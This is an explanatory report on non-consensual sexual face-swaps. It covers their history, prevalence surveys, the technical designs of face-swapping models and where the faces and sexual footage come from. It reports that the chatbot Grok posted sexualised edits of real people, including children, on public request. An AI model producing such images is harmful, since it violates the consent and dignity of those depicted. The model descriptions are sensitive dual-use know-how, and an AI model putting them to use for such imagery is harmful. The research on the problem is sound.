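# Sexual face-swaps made from ordinary footage: how they are built, and why the origin of their material is hard to trace and control

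## What a sexual face-swap is made from

A sexual face-swap is an image or video in which software has replaced the face of someone in sexual footage with another person's face, so that the other person seems to take part in a scene they were never in. Nearly all of this material is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person, recorded or computer-generated, that somebody made or shared without that person's consent. People often call these face-swaps "deepfakes", from "deep learning" (the kind of machine learning behind the software) and "fake", though they now use the word for synthetic voices and text too.

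Every swap involves two people: the person depicted, whose face viewers see, and the performer, whom the camera recorded. The new face replaces the performer's, but the video still shows their body, their movement and the room they were in. Almost all public discussion is about the person depicted. The performer may have agreed to the original recording and its sale, but that agreement hardly covers putting a stranger's face on their body, and some sexual footage never had valid consent. The meaning of "target" varies in the research literature. Survey researchers use it for the person depicted, while engineers often use it for the footage that receives the face.

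Two other kinds of imagery are often grouped with face-swaps. "Nudifying" starts from an ordinary photograph of a clothed person, and a model replaces the clothes with a computed body. It doesn't use a particular sexual video, so there is no particular performer. Wholly generated imagery usually starts from a written description, and the model computes both the face and the body. Döring and Le (2026) draw a similar line between purely synthetic pornography, which resembles no real person, and deepfake pornography, which puts a real person's face or likeness onto existing material. In practice these categories can overlap, because an adapter, a small add-on file often called a LoRA, can enable a general image generator to produce wholly computed pictures of a particular real person.

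### Three kinds of material

The face that goes into the video is the source face, and the ordinary photographs or video it comes from, such as an interview, a film or a holiday clip, are the source footage. Politicians' work routinely produces such material, and Shultz (2026) points out in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that a single official portrait gives a generative model enough to work with.

The sexual video that receives the face is the destination footage. It supplies everything the source footage lacks.

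The third kind of material is easy to overlook because it isn't visible in the result. General face-swapping models and image generators learned what faces and bodies look like from large collections of pictures of real people, who have no connection with either the person depicted or the performer. Provenance is the record of where an image, video or dataset came from and what people did to it afterwards. It differs a good deal among the three kinds of material, mainly because they enter the process at different moments.

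### Models, training and identity embeddings

A model here is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed series of calculations that uses them to turn an input into an output. In a face-swap, the input might be one frame of the destination footage and the output the same frame with a new face.

Training software sets the parameters automatically. It typically starts from random values, runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. Afterward, the developer can delete every training picture and the model will still work.

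Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, narrower set of pictures. An adapter is a version of fine-tuning that takes less computation. It leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and trains only a small number of extra ones, which fit in a separate file. Input at use, by contrast, changes no parameters. A user gives the finished model a picture, and the model computes a result.

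The same holiday photograph can be used in three ways. As one of millions of images in the training data of a general model, it changes the parameters very slightly. In a faceset, a collection of face images of one person, it helps train a per-person model that generates that person's face. In a single-image swap, it is only an input, and a general model that may never have been trained on that face puts it into the video without storing anything from the photograph.

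How can a general model draw a face from one photograph? Many of them rely on an identity embedding, a list of numbers, commonly 512 of them, that represents whose face an image shows. A separate face-recognition network computes it. During that network's training, the software pushes the lists for two photographs of the same person closer together and the lists for different people further apart, until lighting, haircut and expression matter little and identity matters a lot. The single numbers have no plain meaning such as "width of nose". What counts is how two lists compare, and the usual measure is cosine similarity:

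cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows in space. A value near 1 suggests the same person, and one near 0 suggests two unrelated people. A face-swapping model can use the source face's list to determine whose face to draw. Researchers can then use the same measure to check whose face the result resembles, including whether traces of the performer's own face remain (residual identity). The face-recognition network was itself trained on photographs, so even a swap made from one private snapshot depends on the faces of many strangers.

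### From a Reddit forum to a public chatbot

People pasted famous faces onto nude photographs long before the process was automated. The automated version dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos with open-source software. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, and the activity spread to other sites. Volkert and Ajder (2020), in *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes*, surveyed hundreds of marketplaces, forums and chat rooms. They found free software, websites that turned a customer's pictures into a video, and individual sellers taking commissions. They also found users sharing ready-made facesets and trained models of particular celebrities, which let a person make a swap without ever handling the interviews and films that the face came from.

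The best-known of the dedicated sites, MrDeepFakes, started in 2018 and held about 43,000 videos by November 2023. It had a forum where members commissioned videos from one another. The site closed in May 2025, after several newsrooms investigated who ran it. Its operators attributed the closure to the loss of a "critical service provider". In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney seized a group of other sites. Shultz argues that production has meanwhile become less visible, often moving to software that people run on their own computers.

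The next scandal involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X have been able to call on it in public threads since December 2024, and cases of users asking it to undress women in photographs surfaced in May 2025. The requests became widespread after xAI gave Grok image-editing functions that December. A user would reply to somebody's photograph with an instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture underneath. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced around three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 showing children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and the European Commission opened an investigation. In mid-January 2026 xAI announced that X users could no longer have Grok put real people into revealing clothing.

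The practice continued after that. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) sampled two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image they could still retrieve. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of real people made on request. A human annotator reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person pictured lowers the rate to 2.94%. The cases occurred throughout the period, and nine users accounted for a fifth of them.

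These were edits of photographs, much closer to nudifying than to face-swapping, but they are relevant here because they shortened the process. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that used to be needed to make and publish such an image: find a tool, collect pictures of the person, generate the result in private, and post it somewhere. On X, one public reply did all four. There was no longer any destination footage, and whatever performers contributed was somewhere in the training data. The origin of the face was easier to trace than usual, since the original photograph, the request and the result often appeared in the same thread.

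### How many people it affects

No survey counts only face-swaps. In the closest large one, the polling company YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023, using quotas for age, gender and region. The questionnaire described "deepfake pornography" as the use of AI to put other people's faces on pornographic actors, and the researchers counted only respondents who said the material was a deepfake video. Of all respondents, 2.2% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share such material of them. The rate ranged from 0.7% in Belgium to 3.7% in Australia.

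The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites that 2.2% as the share of people who had been depicted in generated intimate images. This is too high because the figure also counts sharing and threats; creation alone comes to 1.2%. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, report that 22.6% of respondents to the same survey had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, most of it without deepfakes.

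The newest figure for adults is about three times higher. A team led by RMIT University in Melbourne surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, and 7% had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2023 one, because the new survey covers any intimate image made or altered with AI, including nudified photographs, and a different mix of countries. In Australia, which took part in both surveys, the figure rose from 3.7% to 7.7%. Some of that rise is probably real, since the tools have become much easier to use, but the change of definition makes it unclear how much.

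*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes what is almost certainly the same survey, judging by its size, countries and researchers. It covered 7,231 people from a market-research company's online panels, of whom 3.2% admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share such images. With rates this low, a small share of careless or joking answers can change the result a lot. People who have done it may also well not say so, which would make the figure too low.

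Surveys and counts of published images also differ on who the victims are. In the RMIT-led survey, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported the abuse, though the women reported worse effects. In the Grok sample, 80.9% of the people depicted looked feminine. Shultz searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found matches for 138 women and nine men. Both kinds of evidence are probably right about what they measure. Surveys cover what people know has happened to them, so they miss anyone who has never found out about a video. They do include threats and blackmail over images that never appear on a public site, which men may experience more often. Website audits count published images, and most of those show well-known women, who are a tiny part of any survey panel.

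Audits can also count people who don't appear in any manipulated images. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) applied a similar search to all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight of them were online. The rest were counted because of other search findings, such as pages that put a politician's portrait next to a link to a nudifying app, and leftover search results for material that may be gone or may never have existed.

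The questions vary even more in surveys of teenagers. In a survey by the child-protection group Thorn, summarised in Indicator's *Synthetic non consensual intimate imagery*, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been the subject of deepfake nudes. In a Common Sense Media survey of 1,314 Americans of the same ages in autumn 2025, nearly one in five had made sexualised AI imagery or knew someone who had, according to Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in an Australian survey of almost 2,000 people aged 16 to 18, at least one in 25 reported AI-related sexual victimisation of themselves or a close friend. When answers can include friends, dozens of respondents may report the same incident at a school, so such figures show how many teenagers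 have some connection to the problem but reveal little about how many have been victims.

All these numbers are about the person depicted. Nobody seems to have counted the performers. Surveying them would hardly work, because a performer whose face has been replaced, and whose name was never on the video, usually won't know it exists.

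## How face-swapping software transfers a face

A photograph of a face mixes who the person is with everything else about that moment: the angle of the head, the expression, the light, a strand of hair across the cheek. A face swap takes identity from one picture and all the rest from another. Cheng, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *IDRetracor*, write any swap as a function:

y = F(x_A, x_B)

Here x_A is a picture of the person depicted, x_B is a frame of the destination footage, and y is the result. No known F separates the two perfectly, so some of the performer's identity remains in y. The designs differ in how F works and in whether each person's pictures are used to train the model or only as input to the finished model.

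Before neural networks, researchers used an explicit formula to separate identity from expression. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives the standard formula for a three-dimensional face model, in which a face's shape is an average shape plus an identity part plus an expression part. Software could estimate these parts from two photographs and swap the identity part. The results were stiff, and an early system needed someone to mark the facial features and hairline by hand. Newer designs learn the separation from pictures.

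For example, a film-maker might, with everyone's agreement, use a long television interview with an actor to put the actor's face in a stunt scene that a double has already performed. The interview is the source footage, and the actor is the person depicted. The stunt scene is the destination footage, and the double is the performer.

### One encoder and a decoder for each person

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder, E, turns an image x into a much shorter list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder, D, turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks together to make the difference between x and D(E(x)) as small as possible. The code is too short to hold every pixel, so it comes to hold the information most useful for redrawing the image.

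The original deepfake program used one encoder and two decoders. Decoder D_A only ever rebuilds pictures of person A, and D_B only ever rebuilds pictures of person B. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

L = average of |x_A − D_A(E(x_A))| + average of |x_B − D_B(E(x_B))|

with the first average taken over all the training pictures of A and the second over those of B. To make a swap, the software encodes a picture of B and decodes it with A's decoder:

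y = D_A(E(x_B))

The training loss L has no term for the swap, which is a by-product of how the parts are connected. *High-Resolution Neural Face Swapping for Visual Effects* (Naruniec, Helminger and colleagues, 2020) describes a film-quality version built at Disney's research laboratory and trained on reconstruction alone.

Every picture that D_A rebuilds shows A, so the shape of A's nose and the distance between A's eyes are always the same, and training can build them into the decoder's parameters. The decoder can get what changes from one picture to the next, such as a turned head, an open mouth or a lamp on the left, only from the code. *SimSwap* (2021), which introduced one of the best-known later designs, also explains that the older design stores the identity in the decoder's parameters, so a decoder works for one person only.

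The encoder has to be shared so that both decoders work from the same kind of code. Two separate autoencoders would also store identity in their decoders, but each would develop its own code. The seventh number might rise in one code when the mouth opens and in the other when the light moves to the left, so A's decoder would produce nonsense from B's code. A shared encoder processes both people's pictures with the same parameters, and similar expressions tend to produce similar codes. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) says only that the architecture "encourages" the encoder to learn what the two people have in common, such as lighting and pose.

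The caution is justified because an encoder could also record which of the two people is in the picture without raising L. A short code makes this wasteful but doesn't rule it out.

In the film example, the software crops the actor's face from the interview frames to make a faceset, and does the same with the double's face from the stunt scene. It trains the model on both facesets. Each frame of the stunt scene then goes through E and then D_A. If the double grimaces while falling to the left, the code reflects the grimace and the tilt, and the decoder draws the actor's face grimacing and tilted.

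The software uses the interview only for training. It uses the stunt scene twice, first for training and then as the input to this last step.

Only the inner face comes from the network. Naruniec and colleagues applied a mask so that the loss ignored everything outside the facial features, then blended the new face into the original frame while keeping that frame's broad pattern of light and shade.

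There can be more than two decoders. Naruniec and colleagues filmed nine volunteers and used footage of six to train one encoder with eight decoders, one for each person and a second for each of the two people filmed under two kinds of light. Any of the recorded performances could then appear with any of the faces. Training on several people also gave more faithful expressions than training on two, so a swap between A and B can depend on footage of people who appear in neither video. *Learning Dynamic 3D Geometry and Texture for Video Face Swapping*, later work from Disney, kept the shared encoder but had the separate decoders produce a three-dimensional surface and its texture, because flat images had generalised poorly to new camera angles.

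The main drawback is that every new pair of people needs new training. Dolhansky and colleagues at Facebook needed many thousands of swapped videos of paid actors for research on detection. One group of 857 people contained more than 360,000 possible pairs, and the researchers estimated that training a model for each pair would take a single graphics processor almost 1,000 years. They instead trained 6,683 pairwise models, which took 18 processor-years.

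This hardly matters to somebody who wants a single celebrity's face, and the design was popular in the early years. For *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) collected 1,869 face-swapped videos from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili in early 2020. Uploaders had named the software for 241 of the 1,062 YouTube videos, and 94.2% of those 241 were made with the same program, a per-person autoencoder. The method behind the other 821 is unknown. All the Bilibili videos came from a phone app that needed one photograph and whose method was unpublished. Pu and colleagues left out pornography, so their figures are only indirect evidence about sexual face-swaps.

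### One photograph and an identity embedding

A single-image swap avoids the repeated training by moving identity out of the parameters and into the input. Its generator, G, takes the identity embedding of the source face together with a frame of the destination footage:

y = G(id(x_A), x_B)

The function id is the face-recognition network, whose parameters no longer change. *ID-Eraser* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists eight published face-swapping models that all have a component for extracting identity from the source face, and calls this the dominant design in modern systems.

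*FaceShifter* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2019), developed at Microsoft Research and Peking University, is an early and clear version. It converts the source face into one list of numbers with no information about position. It converts the destination frame into a stack of maps, from coarse to fine, that record where each shadow, edge and fold is. Representing pose and light requires this spatial detail, whereas identity is meant to stay the same wherever the face is in the frame.

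The generator builds the picture up level by level. At each level it computes two versions of its intermediate values, one adjusted to fit the frame's map (a) and one adjusted to fit the identity embedding (i), and mixes them:

h = (1 − M) × a + M × i

M is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at every position. Values close to 1 give more weight to the identity embedding, and values close to 0 give more to the frame. The network computes a new mask for each picture, which is meant to give identity the most weight around the eyes, the mouth and the outline of the face.

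How can anyone train such a generator? The autoencoder always has a correct answer to compare its output with, namely the picture that went in. For a swap between two strangers there isn't one, since no photograph shows one person with exactly the pose, expression and light of another. FaceShifter instead measures separate properties of the output. One loss compares identities:

L_id = 1 − cos(id(y), id(x_A))

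It shrinks towards 0 as the result comes to resemble the source face. A second loss compares everything else:

L_att = ½ × the sum over levels k of |att_k(y) − att_k(x_B)|²

Here att_k is the map at level k, so the loss grows as the pose, expression or lighting in the result departs from the destination frame. A third loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which trains alongside the generator to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its output as real. Researchers call this arrangement a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A correct output exists only when the same picture serves as both source and destination, and in that case a fourth loss compares the output with that picture directly. Training reduces a weighted sum of all four losses.

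The identity loss and the attribute loss conflict. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that a program that returned the destination frame unchanged would preserve pose and expression perfectly but transfer no identity.

Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping*, put numbers on the conflict. They replaced the general attribute loss with several specific ones. The loss for pose, for instance, is the angle through which the head in the result would have to turn to match the head in the destination frame:

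L_pose = arccos((tr(R_y R_Bᵀ) − 1) / 2)

where R_y and R_B are matrices that describe the orientation of the two heads, and tr adds up the diagonal of their product. Other losses compare expression and the pixels outside the face. When they trained the model on the identity and realism losses alone, average identity similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the pose error nearly tripled. In a later stage of training they removed the identity loss instead. Similarity fell from 0.41 to 0.21, and the pose error improved. How far a swap resembles the person depicted is thus partly a choice that the developer makes when weighting the losses.

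*SimSwap* reached a similar design by starting instead from the autoencoder. It replaced the person-specific decoder with a general one and added a module that injects the identity embedding. To preserve the destination's expression and gaze, it compares the result with the destination frame using features from inside the discriminator. The comparison is loose so that it doesn't bring back the performer's identity.

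FaceShifter also has a neat way of dealing with objects in front of the face. Swapping a face onto itself ought to return the same picture. Where it doesn't, the generator has probably failed to redraw something, such as loose hair or a chain hanging from a turban. A second network takes that difference,

Δ = x_B − G(id(x_B), x_B)

and uses it to restore the missing object in the swapped picture. Only the destination frame contributes here.

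In the film example, the film-maker supplies one still from the interview. The recognition network converts it into an embedding, and the generator combines this embedding with each frame of the stunt scene. No training takes place. If the film-maker deletes the still and the embedding, the model can no longer generate the actor's face, whereas the autoencoder could keep doing so indefinitely.

Li and colleagues trained FaceShifter on three public collections of face photographs. *SimSwap* demonstrates its model on faces excluded from the training data, which confirms that a model of this kind can place a face it was never trained on. A well-known actor may be in the training data anyway, since several of the standard collections consist largely of celebrities. In that case, other photographs of the actor helped train the model, even though the interview is used only as input.

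An embedding of a few hundred numbers also leaves out much of the detail in the actor's face. The generator fills in the rest from patterns in its training pictures and from the frame itself, so part of the resulting face is a plausible guess based on other people's faces.

### Diffusion models and computed bodies

Most single-image GANs process a video one frame at a time, and the face can flicker because small errors differ between frames. Recent video work mostly uses diffusion models instead. Training a diffusion model starts with real pictures or clips, to which the software adds random noise in small steps. In the standard formulation each step is

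x_t = √(1 − β_t) × x_(t−1) + √β_t × ε

where ε is fresh noise and β_t sets how much of it enters at step t. After enough steps only noise remains. A network learns to reverse the process, and generation means starting from noise and removing it repeatedly. Additional inputs, called conditions, steer what appears.

A face-swapping model is conditioned on an identity embedding and information about the destination footage. Many earlier versions blank out the face in the frame and generate a new one in the gap. *DiffSwap++* (2025) reports that these methods often left visible errors or changed the performer's face only slightly, so the result didn't look much like the person whose face was used.

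Blanking out the face also discards details of the performance, because the software has to describe the performer's expression in a reduced form, such as the positions of points around the eyes and mouth. Luo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Source Video Realism*, therefore give their model the complete original clip as a reference, which also gives it direct access to the face it is supposed to replace. An ordinary image-swapping model first puts the new face into a few key frames, which an editor can retouch, and the video model computes the frames in between. The researchers estimate that this reduces frame-by-frame manual editing by a factor of 40.

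*DreamID-V* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses four inputs: the destination video, a mask showing where the face is, a sequence of poses extracted from that video, and an identity embedding. The video and mask are aligned with the output frame by frame. The embedding has no fixed position, and every part of the clip can use it.

All these teams dealt with the missing correct answer by running a swap backwards. They use an existing model to put a second person's face on a real video of one person, then train the new model to put the first person's face back. The real video serves as the correct answer. Shchekotov and colleagues do the same with still pictures.

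When part of a model's training data is the output of an older model, the new model's origin is harder to trace. Luo, Du and colleagues made their training pairs by applying a widely used single-image model to two research collections of face videos, one of which holds about 279 hours of footage. According to Shchekotov and colleagues, the training procedure of that single-image model is undocumented. A research team may therefore be able to name every video it started from and still be unable to name everyone whose face contributed to its model.

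Diffusion methods can also generate more of the picture, so less of it comes from a camera. An autoencoder replaces only the inner face. Li, Wang and colleagues describe a diffusion method that swaps the whole head and also generates the surroundings of the face. A component that Guo and colleagues use to make training clips goes further. It takes a first frame, a last frame and a sequence of poses, and generates everything in between. They trained it on portrait videos, so it isn't evidence about full-body scenes, but the same principle applies to them. If a performer's video supplied only the poses, the result would contain their movement but hardly any pixels from the video.

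With a general image generator and a per-person adapter, no destination footage is necessary at all. Inside the generator are large tables of numbers, and an adapter of the LoRA type changes a table W by adding the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has n rows and n columns, it holds n² numbers. B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, so together they hold 2nr numbers, which is far fewer than n² because r is much smaller than n. Training changes only B and A. When the training pictures all show one person, the adapter stores that person's likeness in its parameters, much as an autoencoder's decoder does, and the general generator supplies everything else.

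A user can supply a written description instead of a destination frame. The generator then creates the pose, body and room from patterns in its training data, so the result is not strictly a face swap.

An adapter file isn't always specific to one person, though. The model of Shchekotov and colleagues is technically an adapter on a general image generator, but they trained it on 4.1 million pictures of 540,000 people, and it works with any source face. Knowing that a file is an adapter therefore isn't enough to tell whether it contains somebody's likeness.

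### How the designs compare in 2026

Two comparisons of single-image methods from 2026 produced no clear winner. In a survey from May, Li and colleagues tested 14 published models on new videos of 1,291 people. One measure was identity retrieval, which is how often a face-recognition network, given the swapped face, picks out the right person from all the source faces. Under normal conditions, a GAN-based model came first with 96.92%. A diffusion model from 2024 reached 95.49%, and one from 2023 only 15.64%. Performance usually dropped when pose, expression or light differed between the two videos. The 2024 diffusion model fell to 88.81%, and the leading GAN only to 95.14%.

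The newest diffusion models weren't in that test. Shchekotov and colleagues included one in October, when they compared their own model with 12 earlier ones on 1,000 pairs of still photographs. They measured realism with a score that compares the generated pictures as a group with real ones, where lower is better. Their model scored 3.13 and the best earlier diffusion model 3.22, both with an identity similarity of 0.40. The best GAN scored 3.88, better than three of the four earlier diffusion models, and had a slightly higher similarity of 0.42. The two GANs with the highest similarity, 0.60 and 0.63, scored more than 8.5 for realism. The latest diffusion models' pictures therefore look the most realistic, but some GANs still produce a closer likeness, so a model's design alone is a poor guide to its quality.

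GANs used to be clearly faster than diffusion models because they compute a picture in one pass through the network, while the best earlier diffusion model needs 28. Shchekotov and colleagues started from a diffusion model and trained it further with a discriminator until one pass was enough. A swap took 0.29 seconds, compared with 5.80 for the earlier model on the same type of processor. They note that this also makes large-scale misuse cheaper.

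They also found a flaw in how the field measures likeness. Developers often train a model against one face-recognition network and then score it with the same network, which makes published similarity scores hard to compare across papers. One diffusion model had an identity similarity of 0.64 by the network it was trained against and 0.39 by an independent one. Their own results also have limits. Each comes from a single training run, they chose the final version of the model using the same 1,000 pairs, and nothing in the training keeps a face steady from one video frame to the next.

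Neither comparison includes per-person autoencoders. Testing them on a benchmark with thousands of pairs would require training thousands of separate models, so there is no recent measurement of whether a model trained at length on one face still beats a good general model that needs a single photograph.

The table shows where each person's images enter, which also determines whether an audit of the training data could find them there.

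| Design | Person depicted | Performer | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-person autoencoder | Training data only (a faceset) | Training data, and input at use | Not needed with two decoders; training data in versions with more |
| Single-image swap | Input at use only (one picture) | Input at use only | Training data for the generator and the face-recognition network |
| Diffusion-based video swap | Input at use (a picture, sometimes with swapped key frames) | Input at use (the whole clip, or the clip with the face masked) | Training data, partly in the form of older models' swaps |
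| General image generator with a per-person adapter | Training data for the adapter | No particular performer | Training data for the generator, which supplies the body and the setting |

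## Where the faces and the sexual footage come from

A per-person autoencoder needs many pictures of the person depicted, so for years face-swapping worked best on people who work in front of a camera. The most detailed measurements from that period come from MrDeepFakes, a site that closed in May 2025. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected titles, tags, descriptions and forum posts from the site's public pages in October and November 2023, but downloaded no videos or images. Uploaders had tagged the person depicted in more than 90% of the roughly 43,000 videos, which gave 3,803 names. The researchers then looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, and who together accounted for over 95% of the videos.

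Women made up 95.3% of this group. About 58% were actors and 30% were musicians (one person could count as both). Only 43 people were political figures. Han and colleagues suggest that actors are common partly because so much good footage of their faces is public. Fame would explain the pattern just as well, and these totals aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

One unusual case suggests that the amount of available footage can matter more than fame in the choice of faces. The researchers found 38 Guatemalan newscasters, with little or no social media following, in more than 300 videos. Hardly anyone outside Guatemala would know them, but they face a camera at length every working day. However, just two users posted all of these videos, and both described themselves as specialists in Latin American people, so the users' tastes may fully explain the choice.

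The site's rules allowed only celebrities, defined as people with a six-figure following on social media. The researchers looked up the 1,942 most frequently depicted of the 3,803 people and found that 271 (14%) fell far short of this, including 29 with no online presence they could find. The true share was probably higher, because little-known people are more likely to be among those the researchers didn't look up. But some people may have deleted their accounts after finding the videos, in which case 14% could be too high.

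Channel 4 News (2024) looked at the five most popular deepfake sites and found videos and images of around 4,000 people in the public eye, including one of the programme's journalists. That is only slightly more than Han and colleagues counted on one site, so the same people probably appear on several sites, though the two teams may have counted differently.

### Facesets and private pictures

Guides on the MrDeepFakes forum told newcomers to collect thousands of images of a single person. This is slow, so members saved work by sharing their collections, called facesets. Han and colleagues found 711 threads about sharing facesets, and posters asked for payment in only two of them. More than four-fifths of the threads contained links to outside file hosts. The forum therefore often held only links to the pictures, and its closure didn't necessarily remove the pictures themselves.

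Members who wanted a faceset of somebody new were much less likely to get one. Of 326 threads that asked for one, about 40% received any reply and only 8% received a link to a file. Members could therefore get a faceset of a popular actress for free, but they usually had to make one of an unfamiliar person themselves. This must have helped to concentrate the videos on people who were already in many of them. Each of the ten most depicted people appeared in 400 to 900 videos, while over 40% of all the people depicted appeared in just one.

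The effort of collecting faces also affected what buyers paid. Sellers on the forum advertised custom videos at an average of $87.50. Han and colleagues saw signs that buyers who supplied a faceset could get a lower price, and that videos of men cost more, partly because fewer facesets of men existed. These observations come from a small number of public posts, and most negotiations were private.

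Not all the source footage was public. In a random sample of 263 of the 830 paid requests, researchers found 31 in which the buyer offered the seller private or personally collected material, including videos the buyer had filmed of musicians at concerts. Eight requests were openly for people who weren't celebrities, which the rules prohibited. One was for someone the buyer liked, and another was for someone the buyer described as their partner. Moderators removed neither request, and the second buyer later thanked the seller for a video made from "just a few photos".

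### From thousands of pictures to one

A model that has already learned about faces from other people's pictures can work from a few photographs of a person instead of thousands. A per-person decoder learns a face only from that person's faceset, so angles missing from the set are likely to come out badly.

Tens of pictures can be enough for an adapter, because it builds on a generator that can already draw a turned head or a half-closed eye (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, *It Takes a Forum*, 2026). A single-image swap needs one photograph. The number of pictures required has therefore fallen about a hundredfold from the faceset to the adapter, and about tenfold from the adapter to the single photograph.

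Software that worked with little data still had limits in 2023. Han and colleagues examined 141 software repositories that forum members had linked to, and classed 17 as designed to work with little data. Some members praised the results for simple videos, but others complained that the software failed on complicated ones. The market had accordingly split into cheap, quick swaps and expensive commissions. The gap between the two has probably narrowed since, given how well the best single-image models did in the 2026 comparisons.

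Few people outside film, television and music have thousands of varied pictures of their face online, but a great many have one. The newer methods can work from that single picture, but people who weren't celebrities seem to have been targets before those methods appeared. In January 2019, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* already described "everyday women" as targets, with photos taken from the web.

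Making deepfakes also came to require less skill and equipment during the same years. In Jezebel's *Deepfake Porn Is Getting Easier and Easier to Make*, a researcher who had tracked deepfakes since early 2018 said more ordinary women became targets mainly because easier tools removed the early need for good hardware and some programming. No study separates the effect of easier software from the effect of needing fewer pictures.

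There is reason to think that the number of pictures mattered in its own right, though. People can rent a powerful computer or hire someone with the skill, but neither helps much if only a handful of photographs of a neighbour exist. The need for many pictures was the only old requirement that depended on the person depicted, and it protected private people without their having to do anything.

The clearest sign that having little public footage no longer protects people comes from schools. Pupils usually have far less of it than actors do, yet Medeiros and colleagues cite reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023 of students using nudifying software on classmates. These cases involve nudifying rather than face-swapping, but the perpetrator needs the same material, an ordinary photograph.

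### Adapters on two forums in 2025

Medeiros and colleagues studied what people now share with one another. They collected 282,154 comments from a recurring discussion on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI imagery. The material covers 9 June to 21 November 2025. They analysed only the text, not the images. Two researchers labelled a sample by hand, then a trained classifier sorted the 4chan comments by purpose, and a keyword search identified the files and services they mentioned.

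The 4chan discussion restarted in a new thread several times a day, and each thread linked to the same guides. The researchers found 156 adapters through those guides, depicting 141 celebrities, all women. Many of the guides had disappeared by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

The 156 were a small selection from a much larger stock. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted 34,440 models that uploaders had tagged as celebrities in data from a large public model-sharing site. The site removed models of real people in May 2025, and one 4chan user complained of having to make new ones privately.

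On MrDeepFakes, threads about face data made up a fifth of all threads in the sections that Han and colleagues studied. On 4chan two years later, comments mentioned adapters 13,834 times and collections of pictures only 1,869 times. The two forums differ in many ways, and a count of threads isn't the same as a count of mentions, but the figures are consistent with a shift from exchanging pictures to exchanging adapters. An adapter contains only numbers, so someone who downloads one can't look through the source pictures and perhaps recognise the film they come from, as they could with a faceset.

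Most of the teaching comes from a small group the researchers call educators, who share files and guides or answer technical questions. People in this role wrote about 1.3% of the 4chan comments. Almost all comments were anonymous, so the researchers could follow only the 391 users who had chosen a name. Of these, 71 began posting images after first taking part in some other way, and 40 of those 71 had previously exchanged comments with an educator.

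Medeiros and colleagues infer that educators help turn onlookers into producers. This is plausible, but they don't report what share of the named users who never posted an image had also talked to an educator. If it was similar to the share among those who did post, contact with educators would be little more than a sign of being active on the forum.

Asking other people for an image rarely worked. The researchers counted 17,702 such requests, and only 62 received a reply containing an image or file. Their classifier misses some replies, so the real number is somewhat higher, but most people who asked evidently got nothing in public. They had good reason to learn to make the images themselves or to pay for them.

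The researchers identified 6,098 comments in which users requested celebrities and 190 in which they requested people they knew in real life. Overall, 1,259 comments, or 0.45%, concerned private individuals in some way. One user reported having made adapters of "every girl I know". These comment counts are weak evidence of how many adapters people make of private individuals, because an adapter of a colleague interests almost nobody but its maker, whereas one of an actress is useful to thousands of strangers, so people share and discuss it.

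The Reddit forums were mostly a place to advertise. Medeiros and colleagues found 54 commercial nudifying services there, in 3,683 posts and comments. Two-thirds of those posts and comments contained a referral link that could earn the poster credits. These services' customers supply the photographs themselves, so there is no shared collection of faces that a researcher could count or that anyone could ask a host to delete.

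### The performer's side

Researchers have learned far less about the destination footage. MrDeepFakes let uploaders tag the person whose face was used, and those tags made it possible to count 3,803 people. The data Han and colleagues collected had no equivalent field for the performer. They acknowledge that using sex workers' bodies without consent also harms those workers, but leave the subject to "future work".

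In their paper, one moderator who took commissions described specialising in putting today's celebrities into pornographic films from the 1970s. The performers in those films may now be in their seventies, and some will have died. Any release forms they signed were written before anyone could have foreseen the technique.

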